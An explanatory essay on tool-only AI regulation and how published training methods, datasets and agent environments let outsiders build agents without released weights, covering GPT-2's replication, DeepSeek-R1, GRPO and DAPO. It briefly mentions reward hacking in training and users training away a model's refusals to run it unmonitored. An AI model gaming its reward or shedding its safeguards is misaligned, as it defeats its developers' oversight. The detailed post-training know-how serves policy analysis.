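# Published training recipes, datasets and agent environments: rebuilding AI agents without released weights

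## Tool-only AI proposals and how a language model is turned into an agent

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as running commands or editing files, and reacting to the results. Most agents now in use are built around a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. Some researchers and campaigners want governments to adopt a tool-only regime, which would permit AI that informs or assists people but forbid or tightly control autonomous agents of general competence. Policymakers designing such a regime would have to account for the models that developers release for download, and also for the training methods, datasets, practice tasks and code that developers publish. Outsiders with enough computing power can use this published material to train their own models, and how capable those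 models turn out to be is largely an empirical question.

### Tools and agents

A language model used as a tool affects the world only through a person, while an agent acts directly and chooses each step based on the result of the last. To fix a software bug with a tool, a programmer pastes the faulty function into a chat window and the model suggests a corrected version. The programmer judges whether the suggestion makes sense, runs it, and submits it to the project. An agent with the same job searches the project's files for the fault, edits one of them, runs the tests, reads the error message when a test fails, tries a different edit, and submits the change once the tests pass. A person may see the work only at the end.

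A single model is enough for this example. *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre, 2025) accordingly treats the difference as a spectrum, from passive systems that give users information to act on to autonomous systems that act with little outside input or oversight.

Reliability also determines where on the spectrum a system is useful, because errors compound. If a task takes 20 steps and every one has to go right, a system that gets each step right 97% of the time finishes the task only about half the time (0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54). In March 2025, Aguirre attributed the tool-like character of chatbots mostly to this kind of incompetence and only partly to design. A system that is a tool because it is unreliable will stop being one as it improves, which is a reason to want rules in place before then.

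### Aguirre's argument

Aguirre is a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and executive director of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology. His essay is a useful example of a tool-only proposal because he gives numbers for most of what he proposes.

Aguirre's argument starts from three properties of AI systems: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of tasks) and intelligence (competence at them). Many systems rank high on one or two. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins very well but does only that. A self-driving car acts by itself, but only on roads. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, could discuss almost any subject, but it fell short of experts and did little without a user. In Aguirre's view, only humans had so far combined all three properties at a high level. A machine that did so could replace people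 entirely, whereas systems without that combination make people more productive.

Aguirre's main worry is control. Developers train general systems instead of programming them line by line, so they cannot fully predict what a system will do, or even what kinds of thing it will do. Autonomy removes the person who might have caught unexpected behavior. If the system also has superhuman speed and competence, supervision fails for a more basic reason, which Aguirre takes from cybernetics. A controller needs roughly as many degrees of freedom as the thing it controls. He compares a person in charge of a superintelligent system to a fern in charge of General Motors. He argues that even perfect obedience would not prevent concentrated power, arms races between states or mass automation. The fern comparison is more persuasive for superintelligence than for the agents just short of it, and Aguirre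 admits that the formal results behind the claim are less thorough than proofs in pure mathematics.

He thinks society would give up surprisingly little, because scientists could still have very powerful tools, provided that people kept the important decisions and any autonomous component came with a guarantee limiting its actions. Ideally, the guarantee would include a probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure. He accepts that some cures would come later and considers this a real loss.

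Of the three properties, autonomy is the hardest to restrict. Aguirre concedes in a note that it may be difficult to create a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. In a table of abilities that AI still lacked, he gave 90% odds that human-level agency would come from combining existing models with known techniques, 5% that it would come from scaling models alone, and 5% that it would come from new techniques. If that is about right, most of what separates a permitted tool from a forbidden agent is a set of known techniques, which spread through papers and code repositories.

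### The four measures

The essay's first proposed measure is oversight of compute, meaning the calculation that AI requires and the hardware that performs it. A standards body would define how to count the arithmetic operations (FLOP) behind a model, and developers would report the totals for any model above 10²⁵ FLOP in training or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second in operation. The second threshold corresponds to roughly a thousand Nvidia H100 chips running a model. Developers could at first submit good-faith estimates each quarter, and would later provide cryptographic attestation.

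The rules count compute from more than a single training run. A model's total also includes the compute of any earlier model it was adapted from and any model whose outputs it was trained to imitate. A small team that used little compute to train on a large model's published answers would therefore have a large model under the rules. The team could calculate the total only if the larger model's developer had disclosed its own figure.

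Aguirre would also cap compute, starting at 10²⁷ FLOP behind any model's output and 10²⁰ FLOP per second in operation, with both limits adjustable. He focuses on hardware because software is easy to copy and move across borders, while only a handful of firms make advanced chips. Those chips could enforce the limits by revealing their location through signal timing, blocking connections to chips outside an approved list, or shutting down until a regulator renews their licence.

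Aguirre expects the caps to become less effective over time. He cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell 2.5-fold each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁷ FLOP now would take 10²⁶ in about two and a half years and 10²⁵, the reporting threshold, in five. He proposes lowering the cap as methods improve. Regulators would have to do this more often if better methods spread faster.

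The third measure is strict liability for anyone who builds or operates a system high in all three properties. An injured party would not need to prove fault, and all the firms responsible would share the liability. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability by showing that a system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable, or that its compute is at most a tenth of the caps.

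Last comes tiered regulation, which turns on what Aguirre calls a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe.

| Tier | Systems covered | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one of them | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly a safety case |
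| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing bounded risk, with controllability and a non-removable off-switch |
| RT-4 | Above either compute cap | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited on the same terms |

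The scheme thus leaves a narrow legal route for autonomous general systems below the caps. A draft international agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress rely more on outright prohibition. On the essay's home page, *We must not build AI to replace humans*, Aguirre presents his four measures as technically and politically feasible, though in the essay he says that political and social will is what is missing.

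He defines a system as strongly autonomous if it performs long tasks without much oversight, or if someone can easily make it do so. A passive system must remain very limited in its ability to act "even under modest modification". How easy or modest a modification is depends on what instructions are available. Under these definitions, a model could move up a tier without being changed, because somebody had published a good method for turning it into an agent.

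### From text predictor to agent

A language model is a neural network. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets those numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) divides development into stages that draw on different resources and are sometimes carried out by different organisations.

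Pretraining comes first and uses the most data and compute. Developers collect vast amounts of text, filter it and remove duplicates. The network predicts how a passage continues, and the training program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct continuation more likely. This takes weeks or months, with as many as trillions of examples and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Aguirre put the training compute for the leading models of early 2025 at 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of knowledge and can continue almost any text, but doesn't reliably answer questions, let alone complete tasks.

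Post-training is everything developers do to the weights after pretraining. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is any further training of an existing model on additional data, and in supervised fine-tuning the model learns to imitate worked examples. Each example is a question with a good answer or, for an agent, a full record of commands, results and corrections on a task that ended well. This stage needs far less compute than pretraining, but it takes a lot of skilled labour unless another model writes the examples. In distillation, a "student" model trains on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading system. The student models had already been pretrained, so the examples did not replace that stage. Distillation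 alone cannot advance the frontier, because it needs a teacher to copy, but it can spread abilities even from models whose weights are secret. After supervised fine-tuning, the model follows instructions and reproduces the working habits in its examples.

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts instead of from examples. It tries a task and receives a score, and training makes the behaviour that led to good scores more likely. People can supply the scores by rating answers. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check can supply them, and the method is then called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For the software bug, the developer needs a copy of the project, a workspace where the model can run commands, and tests that fail before the repair and pass after it. A task, a workspace and a check together form an environment. Nobody has to write out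 the solution, so the scarce inputs are good environments and the compute to generate very many attempts. The result is another set of weights, for a model that has practised working through problems at length.

Bengio and colleagues found that improvements since January 2025 had come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, whereas earlier gains had come largely from bigger models and more pretraining.

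The final step turns the model into a working agent without changing its weights. A program called a scaffold converts the model's output into actions. It gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a file for notes. When the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again, repeating until the job is done or the budget runs out. More elaborate scaffolds use a second copy of the model to check the first one's work. Building the scaffold takes software engineering once, while running the agent takes compute every time. A basic loop is a short program, but it cannot make a model reliable enough for a 20-step task. Developers therefore also retrain models to use tools and scaffolds well, so an agent's skill lies partly in the weights and partly in the code around them.

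### Why control settles on the weights

Pretraining and post-training produce one set of files, the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own or rented hardware, fine-tune it for new purposes and put any scaffold around it, without repeating the work that made it. This avoids a large expense, since leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

Regulators also cannot take back this saving, because anyone who has kept a copy of a model can share it again. Removing it from hosting sites stops only casual users. People with a copy can train away the model's refusals and use it where no provider is monitoring it. Models kept secret can be stolen, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025. Aguirre would give open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) no exemption from safety rules, and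 he wants regulators to assume that users will remove any safeguards they can.

He goes further in the chapter *Engineering the future*, where he calls for "strong restrictions as to what can be publicly released", by analogy with details about nuclear and explosive technology. His immediate concern there is powerful systems that people can download and modify. The analogy is broader, because states guard design information about nuclear weapons as well as the finished devices. He does not say there whether a training method or a set of environments should count as such information.

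If no developer released weights, outsiders' ability to build agents from published material would depend on whether they already had a base model. If they had to start with an untrained network, they would need a pretraining corpus and the compute to train on it before any published post-training method could help. A ban imposed now would come after years of open releases, so they could start with a base model already saved on their own disks. They would still need examples, environments and a method that works.

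## What can be published besides weights, and how to tell what each item adds

Developers publish five kinds of material that help others build agents: method descriptions, working code, datasets, environments and base models. Some are ideas that people can pass on by explaining them, and others are files that someone has to copy. They also differ in what the recipient still has to supply.

A method description covers the stages of training a model, the data for each stage, and how the training program scores and corrects the model. Because it is an idea, a reader can retell it from memory, and another team can arrive at it without seeing the paper. The reader has to find everything else, including data, chips, a programmer who can turn the description into software and, for a post-training method, a base model.

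Working code can be published as a file, but a good programmer who understands the method can write a replacement. The code also records small settings and tricks that papers omit. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, an October 2025 post about a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, notes that many of the latest improvements existed only in the contest's code repository. Someone who has the code needs much less skill, but still needs data and chips.

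A dataset is harder to replace. Another team can gather a similar one if it knows how the first team chose its sources and those sources are still online, but the details will differ. To train a model on a published dataset, a team also needs training code and chips, plus a base model if the dataset consists of post-training examples.

An environment is a bundle of files. The idea behind one is often simple, such as reintroducing a bug that somebody fixed and keeping the tests, but somebody has to build and debug each environment. To train a model with it, the user needs training code, enough compute for many attempts, and a model that already succeeds some of the time, since a model that always fails gets no reward to learn from.

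A base model is a set of weights, so no description can replace it. A user needs only the hardware to run and adapt it.

### Where the base model came from

Many published recipes start from somebody else's base model. In July 2026 vineeth98, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, set up a contest to fine-tune Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, until it scored 57% on a set of school mathematics problems. Within three days the best time on a single chip fell from about 12 minutes to 1 minute 44 seconds. That time excludes the pretraining Alibaba had already done, so the contest shows how quickly people can adapt released weights but does not show what they could do without them.

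Unlike a recipe that starts from released weights, a recipe plus an open corpus, meaning pretraining text that anyone can download, counts as diffusion without weights. Andrej Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025) is a public codebase that starts from an untrained network and covers every stage up to a simple chatbot. It downloads text but no weights. If every developer stopped releasing weights, *nanochat* would work as before, while new entrants to the Qwen contest would depend on old copies of the model.

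Datasets written by another model fall in between. Publishing them releases no weights, but the text carries over some of what the teacher model learned with its own compute. Under Aguirre's rules, that compute would count towards the student model's total.

### When publication helps misuse more than protection

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publishing research gives more help to people who want to misuse it than to people trying to stop them.

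How much a publication helps attackers depends partly on whether they would have the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or getting it from other attackers ("counterfactual possession"). Publication changes little if they would, or if they cannot absorb and apply the research. To use it, they have to notice and understand it, and it has to be sufficient for their purpose. Some papers contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without a large investment and further know-how.

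Publication therefore most helps people who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not skilled enough to have found it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this zone depends on what is published. A deep insight is most useful to strong teams that had nearly found it themselves. Code helps weaker teams, because strong ones could have written it from the paper. Weights help people who cannot afford the training.

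Publication can also help defenders, by warning them of a problem or helping them build a countermeasure. How much it helps depends on whether they already knew of the problem, how many more people will now work on it, whether a good countermeasure exists and how hard it is to spread. Publishing a software flaw can help a lot, since a vendor can often write a patch in weeks and send it out automatically. A published blueprint for a uranium centrifuge is much less useful to defenders, because it doesn't help anyone build a better shelter against nuclear weapons. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI research is harder to defend against than a software flaw, because many misuses of AI exploit useful social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes security worse in a significant fraction of cases. They deliberately leave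 out the other benefits of open science, so this conclusion alone is not a case for publishing less.

The framework mainly covers deliberate misuse, though an appendix extends it to carelessness. Under a tool-only regime, the harm to prevent would be anyone building a forbidden agent, whatever the reason. The defenders would largely be regulators and firms that must show their systems are passive. They can use published methods, because an auditor can't judge whether a system would stay passive after modest modification without knowing which modifications work.

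### A test of marginal contribution

The framework suggests a test for any single item. Choose an actor, a budget and a capability of interest, and list what the actor already has. If *H* is that list and *x* is the new item, the marginal contribution of *x* is

*V*(*H* + *x*) − *V*(*H*),

where *V* is the highest level of the capability that the actor can reach within the budget. It is often easier to hold the capability fixed and ask how much money and time the item saves.

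How much an item adds depends heavily on *H*. A set of environments adds nothing for someone with no model to train in them, but a great deal for someone who has everything else. Code adds little for a team that could write it from the paper in a week. No item adds the same amount for everyone, and the contributions of separate items don't sum to the value of the package.

What belongs in *H* is less obvious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar comparison in debates about open-weight models, where "marginal risk" means the risk a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. It warns that small increases can add up to a large one. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't measure models systematically against such a baseline. Shevlane and Dafoe object to part of this reasoning.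 They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, rather than excuse a publication because others will soon publish the same thing or because the literature already contains most of it.

For a regulator, a compromise seems right. *H* would include files that people have already copied, because no new rule will remove them, but not papers that other laboratories would publish next year, because the rule would cover those laboratories too.

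### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019). The model had 1.5 billion parameters (individual weights) and had learned from 40 gigabytes of web text. OpenAI withheld the full model, citing the risk of fake news, impersonation and spam, but published a technical paper, a much smaller model and the code for generating text with it. It knew others could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first and to gain time for discussion.

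OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages, from 124 million parameters in February to 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full model in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the nine months gave OpenAI time to study each size and everyone else time to adapt. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich who replicated the model, had planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

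In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan and Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, worked with colleagues to release a 1.5-billion-parameter model before OpenAI released its own. Neither student had previously worked on language models. The team found or made a substitute for each thing OpenAI had withheld.

| Item | OpenAI in February 2019 | The Brown replication |
|---|---|---|
| Method description | Published | Used OpenAI's paper |
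| Training code | Withheld | Adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI |
| Dataset | Withheld, but briefly described | Rebuilt by following links that Reddit users had upvoted |
| Full-size weights | Withheld until November | Trained afresh with about $50,000 of cloud compute, which Google provided |

OpenAI said that the dataset's pages came from Reddit links with at least three upvotes, but gave few details of how it cleaned them. The students tried to contact OpenAI but failed, so they guessed the missing details. Their model still predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most of the standard test sets.

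For a student with access to the chips, OpenAI's weights were worth roughly $50,000 and the labour of a replication. That labour could be unpleasant, and the Munich post, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, contains long complaints about confusing documentation and error messages, which were more engineering obstacles than scientific ones. For a well-funded state, the weights were probably worth very little. A spammer with little technical skill could not have trained the model, so the weights were worth nearly everything to that person. Solaiman and colleagues found that the people discussing misuse on public forums had a limited understanding of machine learning. The delay therefore kept the model from some of the people it was meant to stop, although it is hard to know whether they would have used the model. In November, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse of the versions already released.

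The full model also helped defenders. OpenAI trained a detector that caught about 95% of the model's output, but considered it too inaccurate to use alone.

The Brown students presented their work as evidence that withholding a model is futile. It is good evidence that one laboratory achieves little by withholding a model when others publish their work, but weaker evidence that a rule for the whole field would be futile, because the students relied on Grover's published code, a public archive of Reddit posts and a public program for collecting the linked pages. If everyone had withheld what OpenAI withheld, the two newcomers would have had to write the training system themselves. Some group would still have reproduced the model, but probably fewer groups would have done so, and later.

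Reproducing GPT-2 has since become much cheaper. Karpathy estimates that the original training run used 32 of Google's TPU chips for 168 hours at $8 per chip-hour, or about $43,000. In January 2026 a model trained with *nanochat* passed GPT-2's score on a combined measure of 22 benchmarks after about three hours on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips, for $73. The cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (2026), Karpathy credits better hardware, software, algorithms and data, but doesn't say how much each contributed. By March training took 1.8 hours, which costs about $43 at the same hourly price.

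These models are tiny by current standards. The January run used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 1/200,000 of Aguirre's reporting threshold, and Karpathy compares talking to a model of this size to talking to a kindergartener. GPT-2 is a measured example of how quickly withholding one fixed set of weights can lose its value when methods, code and data stay public.

### A paper without code

Suppose a leading laboratory publishes a paper on a new reinforcement learning method that makes agents much more reliable on long software tasks. The paper gives the training stages and main settings, but the laboratory releases no code, environments or weights.

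A rival laboratory could implement the method quickly but might have been close to finding it anyway, and a hobbyist could do nothing with it. The more useful case to consider is a university group with an open-weight base model, some chips and a few environments of its own. How much that group gains depends on how hard it is to turn the paper into a working program.

In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured something similar, with AI agents in place of the university group. They asked four agents to reproduce one central result from each of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a major machine learning conference. Where the original researchers had released code, data and weights, the best agent reproduced 41% of the results. The best rate was 27% where weights were missing, and 15% where code was missing but the data were public. Each group contained different papers, so missing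 code may not explain the whole difference. Salunkhe and colleagues also left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost, so the absolute rates are probably low for late 2026. Human researchers did much better in a 2019 effort that the paper cites, reproducing 162 of 255 papers without the original code.

The agents rarely ran out of compute, and failed attempts used 29% of their budget on average. The most common mistake was implementing the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. More careful agents might avoid this mistake, which extra compute would not have fixed.

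AI agents show signs of rapid improvement. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a working GPT-2 training script and a description of the next known improvement, as pseudocode, plain text or a short paper. The agents struggled to reproduce the speed-up even with detailed hints. In March 2026, according to *nanochat*'s record log, *Leaderboard*, AI agents working autonomously found a set of changes that cut training time from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, with no paper to copy from. These were small gains on a small model whose code was already public. Still, if agents can both rebuild published methods and find new ones, withholding code or papers will matter less.

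So the imaginary paper would at first add most for skilled teams that already had a model and environments. The hobbyist could benefit within months, once someone posts a working version. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that publication often prompts further work that makes a result easier to use.

### A dataset without a paper

Suppose a company uploads a large, carefully filtered pretraining corpus without explaining how it filtered it. Skill matters much less in this case, because the training code is already public and the user only has to point it at different files.

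Karpathy made almost exactly this change to *nanochat* in March 2026, when he replaced its corpus with ClimbMix, a dataset from Nvidia. The time to match GPT-2 fell from 2.76 hours to 2.02. The new run also used a slightly smaller network, and three of its seven repeats fell just short of GPT-2's score, though the average passed it. A user can repeat the run without knowing how Nvidia chose the text, by downloading the new files, rebuilding the tokenizer (the program that splits text into units) and starting training with a single command.

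Knowing this might not have helped Karpathy predict the gain either. He had already tried several other well-regarded datasets, and each had made the results worse. An outsider or a regulator may have to train a model on a dataset to find out what it adds.

Users of the unexplained corpus get one improvement of a fixed size. They can't apply the same filter to newer text or build a larger version to train a bigger model. A team with the paper's filtering method but no files could do both, if it could afford to collect and process the raw web pages.

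## Reasoning-model reports and post-training recipes

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes how it trained a reasoning model with reinforcement learning. A reasoning model writes out long working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. OpenAI had introduced the first well-known reasoning model, o1, a few months earlier but kept its training method secret. DeepSeek's model scored about the same as o1 on a hard mathematics test (79.8% against 79.2%), and DeepSeek let anyone download the weights.

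An expanded version later appeared in the journal *Nature*. It gives the training formula and its main settings, the order of the stages, the number of questions in each subject, DeepSeek's data-cleaning prompts, and the cost. DeepSeek did not release the full set of questions or its training code. Anyone repeating the work without DeepSeek's weights would have to collect questions, write the software and find another base model.

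### Reinforcement learning without worked examples

DeepSeek started from V3-Base, its own base model with 671 billion parameters. V3-Base is a mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its parameters, here 37 billion, for each token (a word or piece of a word). For an experimental model called R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped the usual next step of fine-tuning on worked solutions, because its researchers suspected that human solutions would limit what the model could discover.

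The questions covered mathematics, programming, science and logic, and a program could mark all of them. It rewarded a correct final answer and, separately, putting the working and the answer in the right places. The content of the working did not affect the score. DeepSeek did not use a second neural network as the marker because a model in training tends to find answers that such a marker overrates, a problem known as reward hacking.

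R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 training steps. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The score jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length. Over training, the model's reasoning grew longer, and words that signal a check or correction, such as "wait" and "mistake", became five to seven times as common.

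R1-Zero's reasoning built on what its base model, V3-Base, had already learned from a large amount of mathematics and code. Some of the web pages in V3-Base's training text also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that V3-Base could therefore already produce plausible attempts, which reinforcement learning could select and strengthen. A weaker base model might have gained much less from the same training.

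### The four stages of R1

R1-Zero's working was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in four stages and reported scores after each.

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on V3-Base | 77.9 | 24.7 | 43.2 |
| R1, stage 1 | Fine-tuning on a few thousand readable examples | 59.0 | 50.1 | 39.6 |
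| R1, stage 2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning questions | 74.0 | 55.8 | 44.6 |
| R1, stage 3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 62.1 | 45.6 |
| R1, final | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 79.8 | 87.6 | 49.2 |

AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model picks the tested model's answers over those of a reference model. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. A repair counts only if it passes the project's tests.

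Stage 3 is the most informative stage about diffusion. DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on the new examples, about 600,000 of which were reasoning traces from the stage 2 model that had led to correct answers. The resulting model scored higher on AIME than the stage 2 model, even though it had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning. Someone with the base model and these examples could have skipped the first two stages. DeepSeek also used the examples to train several smaller models, which it released.

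DeepSeek put the cost of post-training R1 at $294,000, assuming $2 an hour for each Nvidia H800 chip. The total consists of $202,000 for R1-Zero, $10,000 for the training examples and $82,000 for R1's own training. It leaves out the pretraining of V3-Base and preparatory experiments on a smaller model, so it covers only a successful post-training run by a company that already had a base model and knew what to do.

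### Group relative policy optimization

Both models were trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in 2024. Each round of training has four steps.

1. The current model writes a group of answers to the same question. DeepSeek used 16. The model picks each token partly at random, so the answers differ.
2. The marking program gives each answer a reward, *r*ᵢ.
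3. The training program computes an advantage for each answer, which measures how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group: *A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean) / standard deviation.
4. The training program adjusts the weights to make the tokens in above-average answers more likely and the tokens in below-average answers less likely. A larger advantage gives a stronger push.

Suppose a group of four answers earns rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the two correct answers get an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and the two wrong ones get −1. If only one answer were correct, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The correct answer would then get +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so a correct answer has more influence when correct answers are rare in its group.

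Every token in an answer receives the same advantage. If the model takes 19 good steps and then makes a mistake on the last, training discourages all 20. The method relies on many sampled answers to correct this, since good steps appear more often in correct answers than in wrong ones. The problem is bigger for agents, whose attempts can include dozens of actions with a single reward at the end.

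GRPO also limits how much the model changes in two ways. It penalizes the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy, and it uses clipping to keep a single round from changing a token's probability too much. With a common clipping setting of 0.2, GRPO stops raising a token's probability once the token is 20% more likely than it was when the model wrote the answer.

An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), uses a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to estimate how good an answer should be. GRPO replaces that network with the group's average. In DeepSeek's test on mathematics problems, PPO came close to GRPO after careful tuning. GRPO's main advantages are therefore that it needs less compute and is easier to get working, which also makes it more useful to outsiders.

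### Equal rewards, and the details that DAPO added

If all four answers are correct, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 1. The mean is 1, so *r*ᵢ − mean is zero for every answer. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programs typically add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero.) All the advantages are therefore zero, and the scores don't indicate how to change the weights. The same happens if all four answers are wrong. In both cases, the developer has generated and marked four answers that don't help improve the model. Easy questions cause more of this waste as training goes on, because the model gets more of them right on all four attempts.

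*DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, deals with this through dynamic sampling. The program generates answers to more questions than it needs, discards every question whose answers are all correct or all wrong, and continues until the batch is full of questions with both correct and wrong answers. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) points out that this takes extra computation. The DAPO team still reached the same score sooner with dynamic sampling than without it, partly because a few very long answers already determine how long each round takes. Other researchers were still refining the technique in *Learning from Hard Prompts* (August 2026).

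DAPO was also an attempt to rebuild R1-Zero from the outside. DeepSeek had applied its method to Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight base model from Alibaba, and reported 47% on AIME 2024. The DAPO team took the same base model, wrote a plain version of GRPO and got 30%. It then added improvements one at a time:

| Change | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
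| Let unlikely tokens gain probability faster | 38 |
| Penalise answers gradually as they near the limit | 41 |
| Give every token equal weight, even in long answers | 42 |
| Dynamic sampling | 50 |

The finished system passed DeepSeek's score in half as many training steps. The gain from each change is less certain than the total gain, because it depends on the changes made before it and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems.

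This is a rare measurement of the gap between a published formula and a working system. The DAPO team had the formula and the right base model but still fell 17 points short, and it suspected that DeepSeek had omitted critical details. One was the clipping setting, which limits how much a token's probability can rise in a round. At 0.2, a token with a 1% probability can reach only 1.2%, while one at 90% can rise almost to certainty. The model's answers therefore become more alike, which produces more groups with equal rewards. The team raised the upper limit to 0.28. The expanded R1 report later disclosed that DeepSeek had set clipping at 10 in R1's first round of reinforcement learning and considered the setting crucial.

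Leaving out such details delayed skilled outsiders by about two months, judging by DAPO's appearance on 17 March 2025. DAPO then removed much of the delay for everyone else, because its team released the code and 17,000 mathematics problems with answers that a program can easily check.

Hugging Face started Open-R1 days after R1's release to recreate the data and code that DeepSeek had not published. It planned to distill R1 into smaller models first and do reinforcement learning later. Distillation was easier than what the DAPO team did, but it required access to R1, so Open-R1 would have needed another teacher model if DeepSeek had published only its report.

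### From mathematics to agents

R1 was a poor agent. It could not use a search engine or a calculator, and it scored only 7 points more on SWE-bench Verified than V3, DeepSeek's ordinary chat model. Guo and colleagues attributed the small gain to the time it takes to run a software project's tests, which had kept them from doing much reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks. They expected to fix this in the next version and thought environments for tool use would not be hard to build.

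The formula needs little change for agents. A whole trajectory (the record of an agent's actions and their results) replaces the answer, and the test suite replaces the answer key. It is harder to get the model to succeed at least occasionally, and to keep the chips busy while thousands of attempts of very different lengths run at once. Developers' reports from 2025 and 2026 are mostly about these two problems.

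*Kimi K2* (2025) describes how Moonshot AI generated tens of thousands of examples of tool use for supervised fine-tuning. The company collected more than 3,000 real software tools from GitHub and had language models invent over 20,000 more, in areas from financial trading to robot control. It generated thousands of agents with different instructions and sets of tools, along with tasks and success criteria for each. Other models simulated the users and the tools' responses, including failures, and a judge model discarded attempts that did not meet the criteria. For programming, where a simulation would be too inaccurate, the company ran real code.

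Moonshot then applied reinforcement learning, using a formula that differs from GRPO but also compares each attempt with its group's average. It selected problems of moderate difficulty in advance, for much the same reason that DAPO discards groups with equal rewards. Kimi K2 solved 65.8% of SWE-bench Verified without long reasoning traces. Moonshot released both the base model and the finished model.

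*GLM-5* (2026), from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes a longer sequence. After the main pretraining, the developers trained the model further on long documents and agent data, a stage now known as mid-training. Next came supervised fine-tuning and then three rounds of reinforcement learning, on reasoning, agent tasks and general requests. A model can lose earlier skills as it learns new ones, so the developers also trained it to imitate its own earlier versions. To keep the chips busy, they used separate machines to generate attempts and to update the weights, so neither group has to wait for the slowest attempt. GLM-5 performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on average across eight benchmarks.

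Alibaba's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) covers a much smaller model, which uses 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters for each token. The company generated about 800,000 software repair tasks, many of them by planting bugs in projects from public collections of environments. It kept a bug only if the existing tests failed with it and passed once it was removed. A larger Alibaba model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, then attempted tasks in several scaffolds, and the small model learned from the successful attempts during mid-training. Alibaba next trained separate expert models for software repair, web development and other areas, and distilled them into one.

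The report also shows that more training on trajectories from one scaffold steadily improved the model in that scaffold but helped much less in others. Someone who obtains a set of trajectories may therefore have to adopt the scaffold that produced them.

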